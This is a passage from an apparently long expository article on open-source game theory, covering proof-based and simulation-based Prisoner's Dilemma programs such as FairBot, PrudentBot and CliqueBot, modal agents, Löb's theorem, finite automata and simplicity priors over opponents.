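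A PrudentBot with a proof limit can search PA+1 in its second test. PA+1's consistency axiom gives a short proof that a search in PA fails, however long the search. The second test does need a strong enough system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of this kind about a second system that also assumes the first one's consistency. If the conjecture is true, a program that reasons only in PA may need an enormous proof limit to certify that a search in PA+1 has failed.

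### Which cooperative programs are compatible

The four main kinds of behaviour-based program also cooperate with one another. Oesterheld proved this in 2022 for FairBot, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, a relative of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Let ε be the probability with which grounded FairBot cooperates outright, and θ the probability of defecting against DefectBot that PrudentBot demands of its opponents. If

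0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε,

then any two of the four programs cooperate, and neither designer can gain by submitting something else.

The proof that FairBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other again uses Löb's theorem. Let G be the statement that grounded FairBot cooperates. If G is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So PA proves □G → G, and therefore proves G. Each program thus cooperates with the other as it would with a copy of itself, even though one uses proof and the other uses simulation.

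Proofs in PA can treat grounded FairBot's random choice as a string of random bits. If ε is 1/128, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first seven bits are all 0. Against DefectBot, it defects for 127 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings, which PrudentBot can verify by counting.

If θ is too high, PrudentBot defects and grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε. With ε at 0.05 and θ at 0.99, PrudentBot's designer gets 1.15 on average and grounded FairBot's designer gets 0.95, instead of the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation.

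PrudentBot's designer can avoid guessing ε by setting θ to 1/3, since 1 − ε is at least 1/3 for every ε the theorem allows. The payoffs give the same threshold. Against an opponent that defects against it with probability 1/3, DefectBot earns an average of 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3, which is no more than cooperation yields. CooperateBot still fails the test because it never defects. Two designers who know the payoff table could each work out this threshold independently.

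Oesterheld's proofs do not account for proof limits. Bounded versions of FairBot and CIMCIC provably cooperate with themselves and each other when their proof limits are large enough. PrudentBot's behavior under such limits depends largely on how it runs its second test.

The theorem removes much of the designers' coordination problem. Suppose each designer picks at random from five programs: one fixed spelling of CliqueBot and Oesterheld's four, with suitable ε, θ and budgets. Then 17 of the 25 combinations end in mutual cooperation, and each designer's expected score is 2.36 points. If each program cooperated only with its own kind, only 5 combinations would, and the expected score would be 1.4. If both designers leave out CliqueBot, each gets 3 points whichever of the four they choose.

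They still need a reason to choose from this group. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four, is easier to think of, and takes much less computation than a proof search. CupodBot is not a member of the group, although it seems like a natural one.

The theorem also depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma having one obvious cooperative outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several such outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot face a coordination or bargaining problem, and proof search cannot resolve it.

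## Whether there is only one FairBot

FairBot can be written in as many ways as CliqueBot, but all versions of FairBot cooperate with one another if their proof budgets are large enough, so it is natural to count them as a single program. If designers count all programs this way, by what they do instead of how their code reads, there may be just one simplest cooperator to choose.

### How a formula determines a program's play

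If P means "this program cooperates" and Q means "its opponent cooperates", FairBot's rule is P ↔ □Q, where ↔ means "if and only if" and □ means "PA proves that". A modal agent has a rule of this kind, in which every statement to the right of ↔ about anyone's action is inside a box. The rule may also refer to how the opponent treats simpler modal agents, as PrudentBot's does with DefectBot. If it refers only to the present match, the agent has rank 0.

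Some rules mention P itself, such as "cooperate if PA proves that both programs take the same action". These look circular, but each has exactly one solution as long as P appears only inside boxes. To see why there cannot be two, suppose that P and P′ both satisfy the same rule:

1. If PA proves P ↔ P′, then P and P′ are interchangeable inside boxes.
2. The rule then gives the same result for both, so P ↔ P′ is true.
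3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(P ↔ P′) → (P ↔ P′).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P ↔ P′.

The same fact determines the outcomes of matches. If A is the statement that one FairBot cooperates with a second, and B is the statement that the second cooperates with the first, then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, so A ↔ □□A. A trivial truth such as 0 = 0 satisfies this equation, and there is only one solution, so A is equivalent to 0 = 0 and the FairBots cooperate. The calculation uses only the two formulas, and Barasz and colleagues prove that this holds for any two modal agents. Two of these researchers wrote software that computes the outcomes.

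CliqueBot is not a modal agent. A modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike. If we add a line with no effect to CliqueBot's code and leave its stored copy of the original text unchanged, the new program still cooperates with the original CliqueBot and nobody else, so the two always act alike. But CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the new program.

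If the designer updates the stored copy too, the programs no longer act alike, because each now cooperates only with its own text. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this difficulty with Oesterheld. A program that responds only to behaviour should ignore differences in wording, but two wordings of CliqueBot behave differently. Oesterheld answered that the paper by Cooper and colleagues partly addresses the problem by defining simulation-based programs recursively. Tolerance of different wordings, or "robustness", still has no agreed formal definition. Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist at the paper's poster session found this strange.

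A program can also take the same action as FairBot against every opponent without being as safe. Barasz and colleagues' JustBot does this by cooperating if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, getting 4 while JustBot gets 0. No modal agent can do this, because every modal agent takes the same action against JustBot as against FairBot.

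### Four definitions of the same program

Researchers have written down at least four rules that turn out to define FairBot.

| Program | Cooperates if PA proves that... | Formula for P |
|---|---|---|
| Slepnev's | both programs take the same action | □(P ↔ Q) |
| FairBot | the opponent cooperates | □Q |
| CIMCIC | if this program cooperates, so does the opponent | □(P → Q) |
| Payor's | if PA proves that this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates | □(□P → Q) |

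Slepnev published his rule under the pen name Cousin it in *AI cooperation in practice*. James Payor published the last one, along with CIMCIC's formula, in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023).

The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* gives a quick way to check that such rules are equivalent. Each rule has only one solution, so it is enough to replace P with □Q and see whether the rule still holds. This turns the other three formulas into □(□Q ↔ Q), □(□Q → Q) and □(□□Q → Q), each of which must be equivalent to □Q.

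If PA proves Q, it also proves □Q, and all three statements in brackets follow. Conversely, each of those statements implies □Q → Q. (Payor's does because □Q implies □□Q.) So if PA proves any of them, it proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

Forum posts from 2026 put Payor's rule in terms of betrayal. An opponent betrays a program if it defects even though PA proves that the program cooperates. Payor's program defects only if PA cannot rule out a betrayal. Two such programs cooperate for a simple reason:

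1. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, it has ruled out a betrayal by that opponent, so Payor's program cooperates. It therefore never betrays anyone.
2. PA can confirm this from the code.
3. Each program therefore has a proof that the other will not betray it, and cooperates.

This argument needs neither Löb's theorem nor a sentence that refers to itself. Critch estimates in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) that a similar proof for groups takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. But showing that Payor's program is FairBot requires Löb's theorem, and Payor conceded that the core mechanism "really does echo" it.

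The four routes to this program were not independent, so they are weaker evidence of a focal point than independent routes would be. Barasz and colleagues credit FairBot to Slepnev. Payor already knew the version that relies on Löb's theorem, and looked for another because that version seemed a poor model of how players choose. The equivalence is still useful to designers who know this literature, since they can pick different rules from the table and their programs will still be compatible.

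These programs need large proof budgets, because their equivalence assumes an unlimited search. Against CooperateBot, FairBot needs only a short proof that its opponent cooperates. Slepnev's program has to prove that both programs take the same action. Since CooperateBot cooperates, this means proving that it will cooperate itself, which takes Löb's theorem. A budget that is large enough for FairBot may therefore be too small for Slepnev's program, even against CooperateBot. The rules may also stop being equivalent for players who are confident about each other but have no proof. Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that Payor's approach looks much easier to extend to probabilities.

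### One layer of provability

*Is there only one FairBot?* then asks whether FairBot is the only rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A commenter who worked on the question with the AI model Claude replied that it is, but only among formulas with a single layer of boxes.

Such a formula can ask whether PA proves Q, whether it proves that Q is false, and whether it proves a contradiction, written ⊥. That leaves four possible situations:

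- PA is inconsistent, and so proves everything.
- PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.
- PA is consistent and proves that the opponent defects.
- PA is consistent and proves neither.

A rule chooses one of two actions in each of four situations, so there are 16 rules. An unexploitable program must defect if PA proves that the opponent defects, or DefectBot would exploit it. It must also defect if PA proves neither that the opponent cooperates nor that it defects, or it would be exploited by the opponent that searches PA for a contradiction and cooperates only if it finds one. That opponent always defects, but PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. CupodBot cooperates in that case, so it is exploitable.

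The actions in the other two situations are free, which leaves four rules.

| The program cooperates if... | Formula for P | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| never | ⊥ | defects |
| PA is inconsistent | □⊥ | defects |
| PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates | □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | defects |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | □Q | cooperates |

The commenter is therefore right about one layer. The rule closest to FairBot's is □Q ∧ ¬□⊥, which adds the condition that PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, this condition is always met and seems harmless. But any proof in PA that this program cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that. The program therefore defects against a copy of itself, and it and FairBot defect against each other.

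### Two layers

With two layers, a program can cooperate if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Its formula is □□Q, and it meets both conditions:

- Against its own copy, P ↔ □□P. This is the equation for two FairBots, and its only solution is that both cooperate.
- If □□Q is true, then PA proves □Q. PA proves only truths, so □Q is true, and for the same reason Q is true. The program therefore cooperates only with opponents that cooperate.

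For any given Q, the □□Q program and FairBot also take the same action, because □Q and □□Q have the same truth value. They differ only in what PA can prove about them, and PrudentBot's test depends on that difference. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out by axiom. The □□Q program cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves its own inconsistency. Ruling this out amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. So PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□Q program, which defects in return.

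If two designers each pick at random from FairBot, PrudentBot and the □□Q program, 7 of the 9 combinations end in cooperation and each designer scores 2.56 points on average. If both leave out the □□Q program, each scores 3.

A PrudentBot that runs its DefectBot test in PA+2 would cooperate with the □□Q program but not with a □□□Q program, which also meets both conditions. Each additional box gives another program that meets them, so there are infinitely many.

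The post's author linked PrudentBot's verdict to whether a program is *provably* unexploitable. PA+1 cannot prove this about the □□Q program, because it cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot. FairBot also fails this requirement. If PA proved its own inconsistency, FairBot would cooperate with the opponent that cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA, and PA+1 cannot rule out such a proof.

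Too much caution can prevent cooperation, as Barasz and colleagues' WaitFairBot family shows. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. With K = 0, this is the rule □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ from the table. A larger K makes it harder to prove that the program ever cooperates, because the proof must show that a stronger system is consistent. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) has that consistency as an axiom, and cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. But Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

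The formula also implies that WaitFairBot_K defects against its own copy, because cooperating would require PA+K to prove its own consistency. The family therefore doesn't compete with FairBot as a program for both designers to choose. It does show that designers who add safeguards risk producing a program that even an opponent disposed to cooperate can't verify.

### A simplest cooperator in one vocabulary

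*Is there only one FairBot?* suggests listing modal agents by number of layers within each rank, and then by rank. FairBot is the first program on that list that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. Two designers who both use the list and both conditions will therefore choose FairBot without breaking a tie. They can also write FairBot in any programming language, whereas which program is shortest depends on the language.

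This is the best case so far for a single simplest cooperator, but it gives designers no reason to use the list. The programs on the list are built only from statements about actions, the usual logical connectives and the box. They can't compare texts, so CliqueBot never appears. But in the Lisp-like language that a commenter on the same post sketched, CliqueBot is a single equality test and slightly shorter than FairBot.

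Other designers may think first of simulation. According to *Math for AI safety*, proponents of simulation consider it more robust and "less mind-bending" than the argument from Löb's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues regard simulation and proof as two aspects of the same thing, because a successful simulation proves what the simulated program does. Grounded FairBot is still not on the list, because it acts partly at random and is exploitable.

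How much the choice of vocabulary matters depends on the other designer. FairBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, so a designer who thinks in terms of proof loses nothing when paired with one who thinks in terms of simulation. Against a designer who compares texts, either of them gets 1 instead of 3. Even designers who accept the list may not want its first cooperator. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which has rank 1 and exploits CooperateBot.

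## What the simplest cooperators lose to exploiters

FairBot runs a test that CooperateBot lacks, which protects it from DefectBot. PrudentBot adds another test, which lets it exploit CooperateBot. Each test makes a program longer, so a designer who wants the shortest cooperator has a reason to leave tests out.

### What each check earns

CooperateBot cooperates without checking anything about its opponent. The next simplest cooperators run a single test of how the opponent treats a fixed third program. Duclaux and colleagues include one called TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. FairBot instead checks whether the opponent cooperates with FairBot itself. PrudentBot checks how the opponent treats both PrudentBot and DefectBot. The table shows the score that each row's program earns for its designer, assuming that every proof search has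 a high enough limit.

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | TitForTatBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

TitForTatBot's test protects it from DefectBot, but not from a program that treats CooperateBot better than it treats others. OBot, for example, cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with both, so OBot cooperates with it, and TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot and scores 4 while TitForTatBot scores 0. Among the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main comparison, three exploit CooperateBot, only OBot exploits TitForTatBot, and none exploits FairBot.

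In the small prover language used earlier, the four cooperators look like this:

```
CooperateBot:   C
TitForTatBot:   if proves you C C D
FairBot:        if proves you me C D
PrudentBot:     if proves you me if refutes you D C D D
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot are one token each, `C` and `D`. PrudentBot has 11 tokens and needs one more built-in word, `refutes a b`, which is true if PA+1 proves that program a defects against program b. With a prover, TitForTatBot is no shorter than FairBot, as both have 6 tokens. With a simulator, TitForTatBot is just `run you C`, half the length of grounded FairBot.

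### Why PrudentBot asks about a third program

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, while PrudentBot defects and gets 4. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0, whose move depends only on what is provable about the present match, can defect against CooperateBot and still provably cooperate with FairBot. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

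An agent X with rule φ cooperates with an opponent if and only if φ(Q) is true, where Q is the statement that the opponent cooperates with X.

1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Against CooperateBot, Q is therefore equivalent to a trivial truth, written ⊤, and X cooperates if and only if φ(⊤).
2. Let F be the statement that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves F, so here Q is □F, and F ↔ φ(□F).
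3. By assumption, PA proves F. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □F, which makes □F equivalent to ⊤.
4. Every statement about an action in φ is inside a box, and statements that are provably equivalent are interchangeable there. So φ(□F) is equivalent to φ(⊤).
5. PA therefore proves that X treats FairBot and CooperateBot alike. Since it proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

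The two opponents differ only in how they treat other programs, and a rank-0 agent never asks about that.

A program that compares texts is not a modal agent, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A designer could add a line to FairBot that makes it defect against any program whose text is exactly `C`. The new program would still cooperate with FairBot, but it would not defect against a CooperateBot with one useless extra line.

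A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* described a program and asked whether it had rank 0. The program first searches for a proof, under 1,000 symbols long, that it will defect while its opponent cooperates. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it follows FairBot's rule. Without the length limit, the program has rank 0 and defects against CooperateBot. It also defects against FairBot and a copy of itself, because PA cannot prove that the first search fails.

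With the limit, however, PA can prove that the first search fails against FairBot by checking every proof under 1,000 symbols, since there are only finitely many. The two programs then cooperate just as two FairBots would. Against CooperateBot, a proof that the program defects would cause it to defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists if the limit is high enough. It is unclear whether 1,000 symbols are enough. A program with a suitable limit can therefore exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot without checking anything about a third program. But the main search in both programs must allow enormously long proofs, since it has to leave room for a proof that the first search fails.

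### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues consider the objection that FairBot's cooperation with a trusting opponent is a virtue. They reply with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it is very unlikely to do so. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and cooperating would mean infecting one's friends in return for the virus not mutating. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to do that. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it, or if the host cared about viruses as much as about friends.

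Another argument for defecting against CooperateBots is that designers gain from submitting DefectBot when CooperateBots are common. If a share s of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, DefectBot averages 1 + 3s, which is more than FairBot's 3 when s is above 2/3. PrudentBot discourages designers from submitting CooperateBot by defecting against it, which leaves it with 0.

The virus analogy is weak in one respect, because a virus has no designer, whereas somebody submitted CooperateBot and loses 3 points so that PrudentBot's designer can gain 1. This difference matters only to a designer who cares about the other player, and the payoff table already misstates the preferences of such a designer.

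A purely selfish designer has a different reason to hesitate, because other programs can read PrudentBot and react to how it treats CooperateBot. TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and both designers get 1 instead of 3. PrudentBot's second test therefore gains its designer 1 point against each CooperateBot and loses 2 against each TitForTatBot. If the other opponents are FairBots and PrudentBots, the test raises the designer's average score only when CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.

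For any behaviour, there is a program that punishes it. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards CooperateBot and punishes FairBot. They do not expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, and a designer can reasonably ignore it. TitForTatBot is harder to ignore, because it is short and tests for something that many designers would want in an opponent.

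### JustBot and the choice of test

JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It is TitForTatBot with a different test partner. One commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* assumed that the partner was meant to be CooperateBot and asked what was "just" about cooperating with FairBot, but FairBot is the safer test partner of the two.

A modal agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot exploits TitForTatBot but not JustBot. CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot and passes TitForTatBot's test. But TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot, so the agent defects against TitForTatBot and gets 4. FairBot also cooperates with PrudentBot, so the agent cooperates with FairBot and passes JustBot's test. But PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and so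 the agent cooperates with JustBot.

No other modal agent can exploit JustBot either, because modal agents treat it exactly as they treat FairBot. But a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot's exact text. FairBot is safe against this program because it checks whether its opponent cooperates in the match being played. JustBot is also no shorter than FairBot, since it has to contain a copy of FairBot's text.

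### A test for niceness

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post from August 2026, describes an attempt to find a check that needs less computation than grounded FairBot, which can start long chains of simulation. With n opponents, each call leads on average to n(1 − ε) further calls. For two opponents and ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the number of calls nearly doubles at each level and passes 900 at the tenth. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is a known remedy, but the author hoped to avoid nested simulation altogether.

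The idea was to look for niceness, which means not trying to exploit an opponent that one predicts will cooperate. A program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against all others is itself nice, so such programs should recognise one another.

The first version, which is TitForTatBot's test, simulates the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The post gives a very short program that defeats this test by running its opponent with an empty input in place of a program. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the exploiter cooperates with it. The tester crashes when it tries to run the empty input, so the exploiter defects against it. The post concludes that an opponent can always tell a naive test partner from a real player, and that blocking this one trick would not help.

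Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose each player can replace any program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants in the real match. Then the pure program equilibria produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Tests on sample inputs can therefore support cooperation only if programs cannot distinguish the tests from the real match.

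The second version inspects the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces every call the opponent makes to the tester with C, then checks whether the edited program can still return D. Grounded FairBot passes because both its branches return C after the edit.

This version also had a loophole, because an exploiter can be written to cooperate only if the tester cooperates with DefectBot. The tester does not, so the exploiter always defects against it, but the edit changes the answer to C and the exploiter passes. The revised edit closes the loophole by replacing only those calls in which the opponent runs the tester against the opponent itself. The rules would also have to forbid programs from copying the tester under another name, because the edit would miss calls to the copy.

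Two problems remained:

- The tester fails its own test. It inspects its opponent and never runs it, so there is no call to replace, the analysis reaches no verdict, and two testers defect against each other. The edit would have to cover inspections as well as calls. But if it covered every inspection of altered code, an exploiter could rewrite the tester to "return D", inspect the result and pass.
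- A nice program may fail to recognise the tester. BudgetBot simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. The edit removes the simulation, so BudgetBot passes and the tester cooperates. In the real match, the tester's analysis may take longer than a second, in which case BudgetBot defects and gets 4.

One commenter proposed giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. Simulations would then be finite, but a program could still run out of steps before reaching a decision. Another commenter thought niceness resembled a definition of fairness based on provability. Payor's rule, which looks for a proof that the opponent will not betray it, fits that description. With unlimited proofs, it is equivalent to FairBot's rule, so it cooperates with its own copy but not with a BudgetBot that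 will time out. Proof solves both of the author's problems but brings back the computation-heavy search the author wanted to avoid.

### When unused punishments cost something

In the 1980s, economists found a similar conflict between simplicity and safety in games that two players repeat forever. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) had each player choose a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's action determines the next state. Players prefer the machine with the higher average payoff and, if payoffs are equal, the one with fewer states.

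One familiar machine, the grim trigger, has two states. It cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on it defects forever. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, describes how cooperation between two grim triggers breaks down:

1. Both machines cooperate forever, so neither ever uses its punishment state.
2. One player drops that state. The new machine always cooperates and earns the same with one state fewer.
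3. The other player can now defect in every round without punishment.

Rubinstein found that a threat survives only if the machine also uses its punishment states in normal play, and compared this to institutions that decay when nobody uses them. For example, two machines can go through their punishment phase at the start and then cooperate. This is a Nash equilibrium, but once the opening is over, both players would like to drop the punishment states. Rubinstein's solution concept lets them do so at any stage, which makes full cooperation impossible.

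*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) used the weaker Nash condition. Under this condition, equilibrium payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. With the payoffs used here, the players alternate, in some proportion, either between (3, 3) and (1, 1) or between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The average outcome can be anything from full cooperation to permanent defection.

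*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) reached the more hopeful conclusion that only populations of machines with the highest total payoff can resist newcomers. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) used two machines to show that this result depends on a modified definition of stability. Machine a has three states and cooperates until its opponent has defected twice. Machine b has two states, defects until its opponent cooperates, and then cooperates forever. Every pairing reaches permanent cooperation except b against b, in which both defect forever.

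A player facing only a would choose b, which earns the same with one fewer state. Binmore and Samuelson compare average payoffs across the whole mixed population before they count states, so if even a few opponents are b, a earns more and survives. Under the standard definition, which counts states within each match, Volij proves that the only stable machine is the one-state machine that always defects. The two definitions differ on whether rare opponents can justify keeping an unused defence.

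In the simulations from *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1996), cooperation emerged from a hostile population. It broke down when machines were penalized for being larger, but not when they were penalized for switching states often.

### From automata to source code

Cooper and colleagues point out that grounded FairBot can be seen as simulating a repeated game, so the comparison with automata is close. FairBot has the same weakness. Suppose two designers have submitted FairBots, each extra token slightly reduces a designer's payoff, and the designers can revise their programs in turn. The first can switch to CooperateBot, which still gets 3 and is five tokens shorter. The second can then switch to DefectBot and get 4. The first now gets 0, so switches to DefectBot too, and both end up with 1. Even when length doesn't affect payoffs, FairBot earns no more than CooperateBot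 in a cooperative population, so the population can drift towards CooperateBot.

PrudentBot only adds a step before a designer can switch to CooperateBot. Against PrudentBot, a designer who switches to CooperateBot gets 0, but one who switches to FairBot still gets 3. The other designer, now facing FairBot, can then replace PrudentBot with CooperateBot without losing anything.

CliqueBot escapes this problem because it reads its opponent's text and defects against any shortened version of itself. In the equality language, two CliqueBots stay in equilibrium as long as the five tokens saved by switching to DefectBot are worth less than 2 points. Automata have no such defence, because they observe only actions and cannot detect that the other machine has lost its punishment state.

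Chen proposes a more cautious way to simplify, in which players drop a part only if the result is still an equilibrium. Two grim triggers pass this test, as do two FairBots in the prover language if the only shorter programs are CooperateBot and DefectBot, since switching to either destroys the equilibrium. Designers who foresee the other side's reply therefore have a reason to keep their checks.

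Uncertainty about the opponent is a stronger reason to include the test, since a designer who submits one program for a single game cannot know that the test will be unnecessary. If each token lowers the score by c points, FairBot's test lowers it by 5c. The test gains 1 point against any opponent that defects against both FairBot and CooperateBot, so at a thousandth of a point per token, it raises the expected score if more than one opponent in 200 is of this kind. It gains 3 points against PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot.

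In the prover language, the shortest safe cooperator is five tokens longer than the shortest cooperator. The difference is 22 tokens if CliqueBot has to compare texts word by word, and 405 if FairBot's designer has to write the prover. PrudentBot's five additional tokens gain it a point from each CooperateBot but add no safety, since FairBot is already unexploitable. The programs differ far more in computing time than in length, since CooperateBot answers at once while FairBot may have to search through an astronomical number of proofs.

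## Choosing a program when simpler opponents are thought more likely

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Against this opponent, X gets at most 1, while a different program that defects gets 4. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had reached similar conclusions in the early 1990s about Turing machines that read each other's code.

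That opponent compares texts, but the same problem arises with modal agents. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. A simple example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. As the forum page *modal combat* points out, no program can get TrollBot to cooperate and also defect against DefectBot.

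A designer who expects to meet either TrollBot or DefectBot therefore has to consider how likely each one is. A program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot gets 0 against DefectBot and 4 against TrollBot, while a program that defects against both gets 1 each time. Cooperating with DefectBot gives the higher expected payoff only if TrollBot is more than a third as likely as DefectBot.

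Even a designer who knows the opponent exactly may have no best program. One forum commenter imagined an opponent that finds the largest number in the other program's text, draws a random number, and cooperates if the number in the text is larger. Against this opponent, a designer can always improve a program by writing a larger number into it.

### Weighting opponents by length

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, treat the choice of program as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. A designer assigns a probability w(B) to each program B that the other designer might submit, and then chooses the program A that maximises

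V(A) = Σ w(B) · u(A(B), B(A)),

where the sum runs over all B and u is the designer's own payoff.

A simplicity prior is one way to assign the probabilities. It gives an n-bit program a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose the opponent is CooperateBot with probability c, DefectBot with probability d, or FairBot with probability f. The last two columns of the table show the expected payoffs when all three are equally likely, and when FairBot is a million times less likely than either of the others.

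| Program submitted | Expected payoff | Equal chances | FairBot very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3c + 3f | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| DefectBot | 4c + d + f | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| FairBot | 3c + d + 3f | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| PrudentBot | 4c + d + 3f | 2.67 | 2.50 |

FairBot has a higher expected payoff than DefectBot only if 2f > c, where f and c are the chances of meeting FairBot and CooperateBot. The chance of meeting DefectBot makes no difference, because both programs get 1 against it. If each behaviour has just one program, f/c is 2^(CooperateBot's length − FairBot's length), with lengths in bits, so FairBot's code must be less than one bit longer than CooperateBot's.

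In the small prover language, CooperateBot is one word and FairBot is six. If each word takes four bits, FairBot is 20 bits longer than CooperateBot and so about a million times less likely (see the last column). A designer with these beliefs should prefer DefectBot to FairBot.

No program, including DefectBot, does better than PrudentBot against any of the three opponents. The highest payoff in the game is 4, no program gets more than 1 from DefectBot, and none gets more than 3 from FairBot because FairBot is unexploitable. But PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot is only about a millionth of a point when FairBot is this rare. PrudentBot is also ten words longer and has to search for proofs, so almost any penalty for code length or computing time makes DefectBot the better choice.

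### Other opponents and other languages

Many programs behave like CooperateBot, and many behave like FairBot, so a designer should add up the weights of all versions of each. Counting the extra versions is unlikely to help FairBot. If CooperateBot had only one version, FairBot would need more than 524,288 versions as short as the six-word one, which is more than one in every 32 possible six-word strings. CooperateBot has extra versions too, including FairBot with its two texts swapped, `if proves me you C D`. Nobody can compute the totals exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether two programs always act alike.

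Adding other kinds of opponent matters more. TitForTatBot is as long as FairBot in the prover language, and FairBot gets 3 against it while DefectBot gets 1. Including TitForTatBot means FairBot's code can be up to two bits longer than CooperateBot's. CupodBot is also as long as FairBot if the language treats proofs of cooperation and defection alike. FairBot gets 4 against CupodBot and DefectBot gets 1, which raises the limit to about 2.8 bits, still far below 20.

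The choice between FairBot and PrudentBot depends on how quickly the weights fall as programs get longer. A forum commenter extended TitForTatBot into a series. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. FairBot gets 3 against every level. PrudentBot gets 4 against level 0 but only 1 against every level above it. It defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against it, and the same mutual defection follows at each higher level.

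If each level is b bits longer than the one below, the combined weight of all the higher levels is 1/(2ᵇ − 1) times that of level 0. PrudentBot therefore does better than FairBot only if b is more than about 1.6, and adding a single four-bit word per level is more than enough. So a simplicity prior favours exploiting CooperateBot, even though infinitely many programs in the series punish doing so.

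A different reference machine can reverse the comparison between FairBot and DefectBot. Müller's recipe gives a machine on which FairBot takes one bit, while CooperateBot and DefectBot take five each. FairBot is then 16 times as likely as either, and the expected payoffs are 1.17 for DefectBot, 2.89 for FairBot and 2.94 for PrudentBot. Two designers who both apply a simplicity prior correctly could therefore disagree about whether to cooperate because they use different reference machines.

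### Random programs and submitted programs

The greater weakness of this prior is that designers do not write programs at random. In the prover language, the prior assigns almost half of the probability to CooperateBots, which a selfish designer has little reason to submit.

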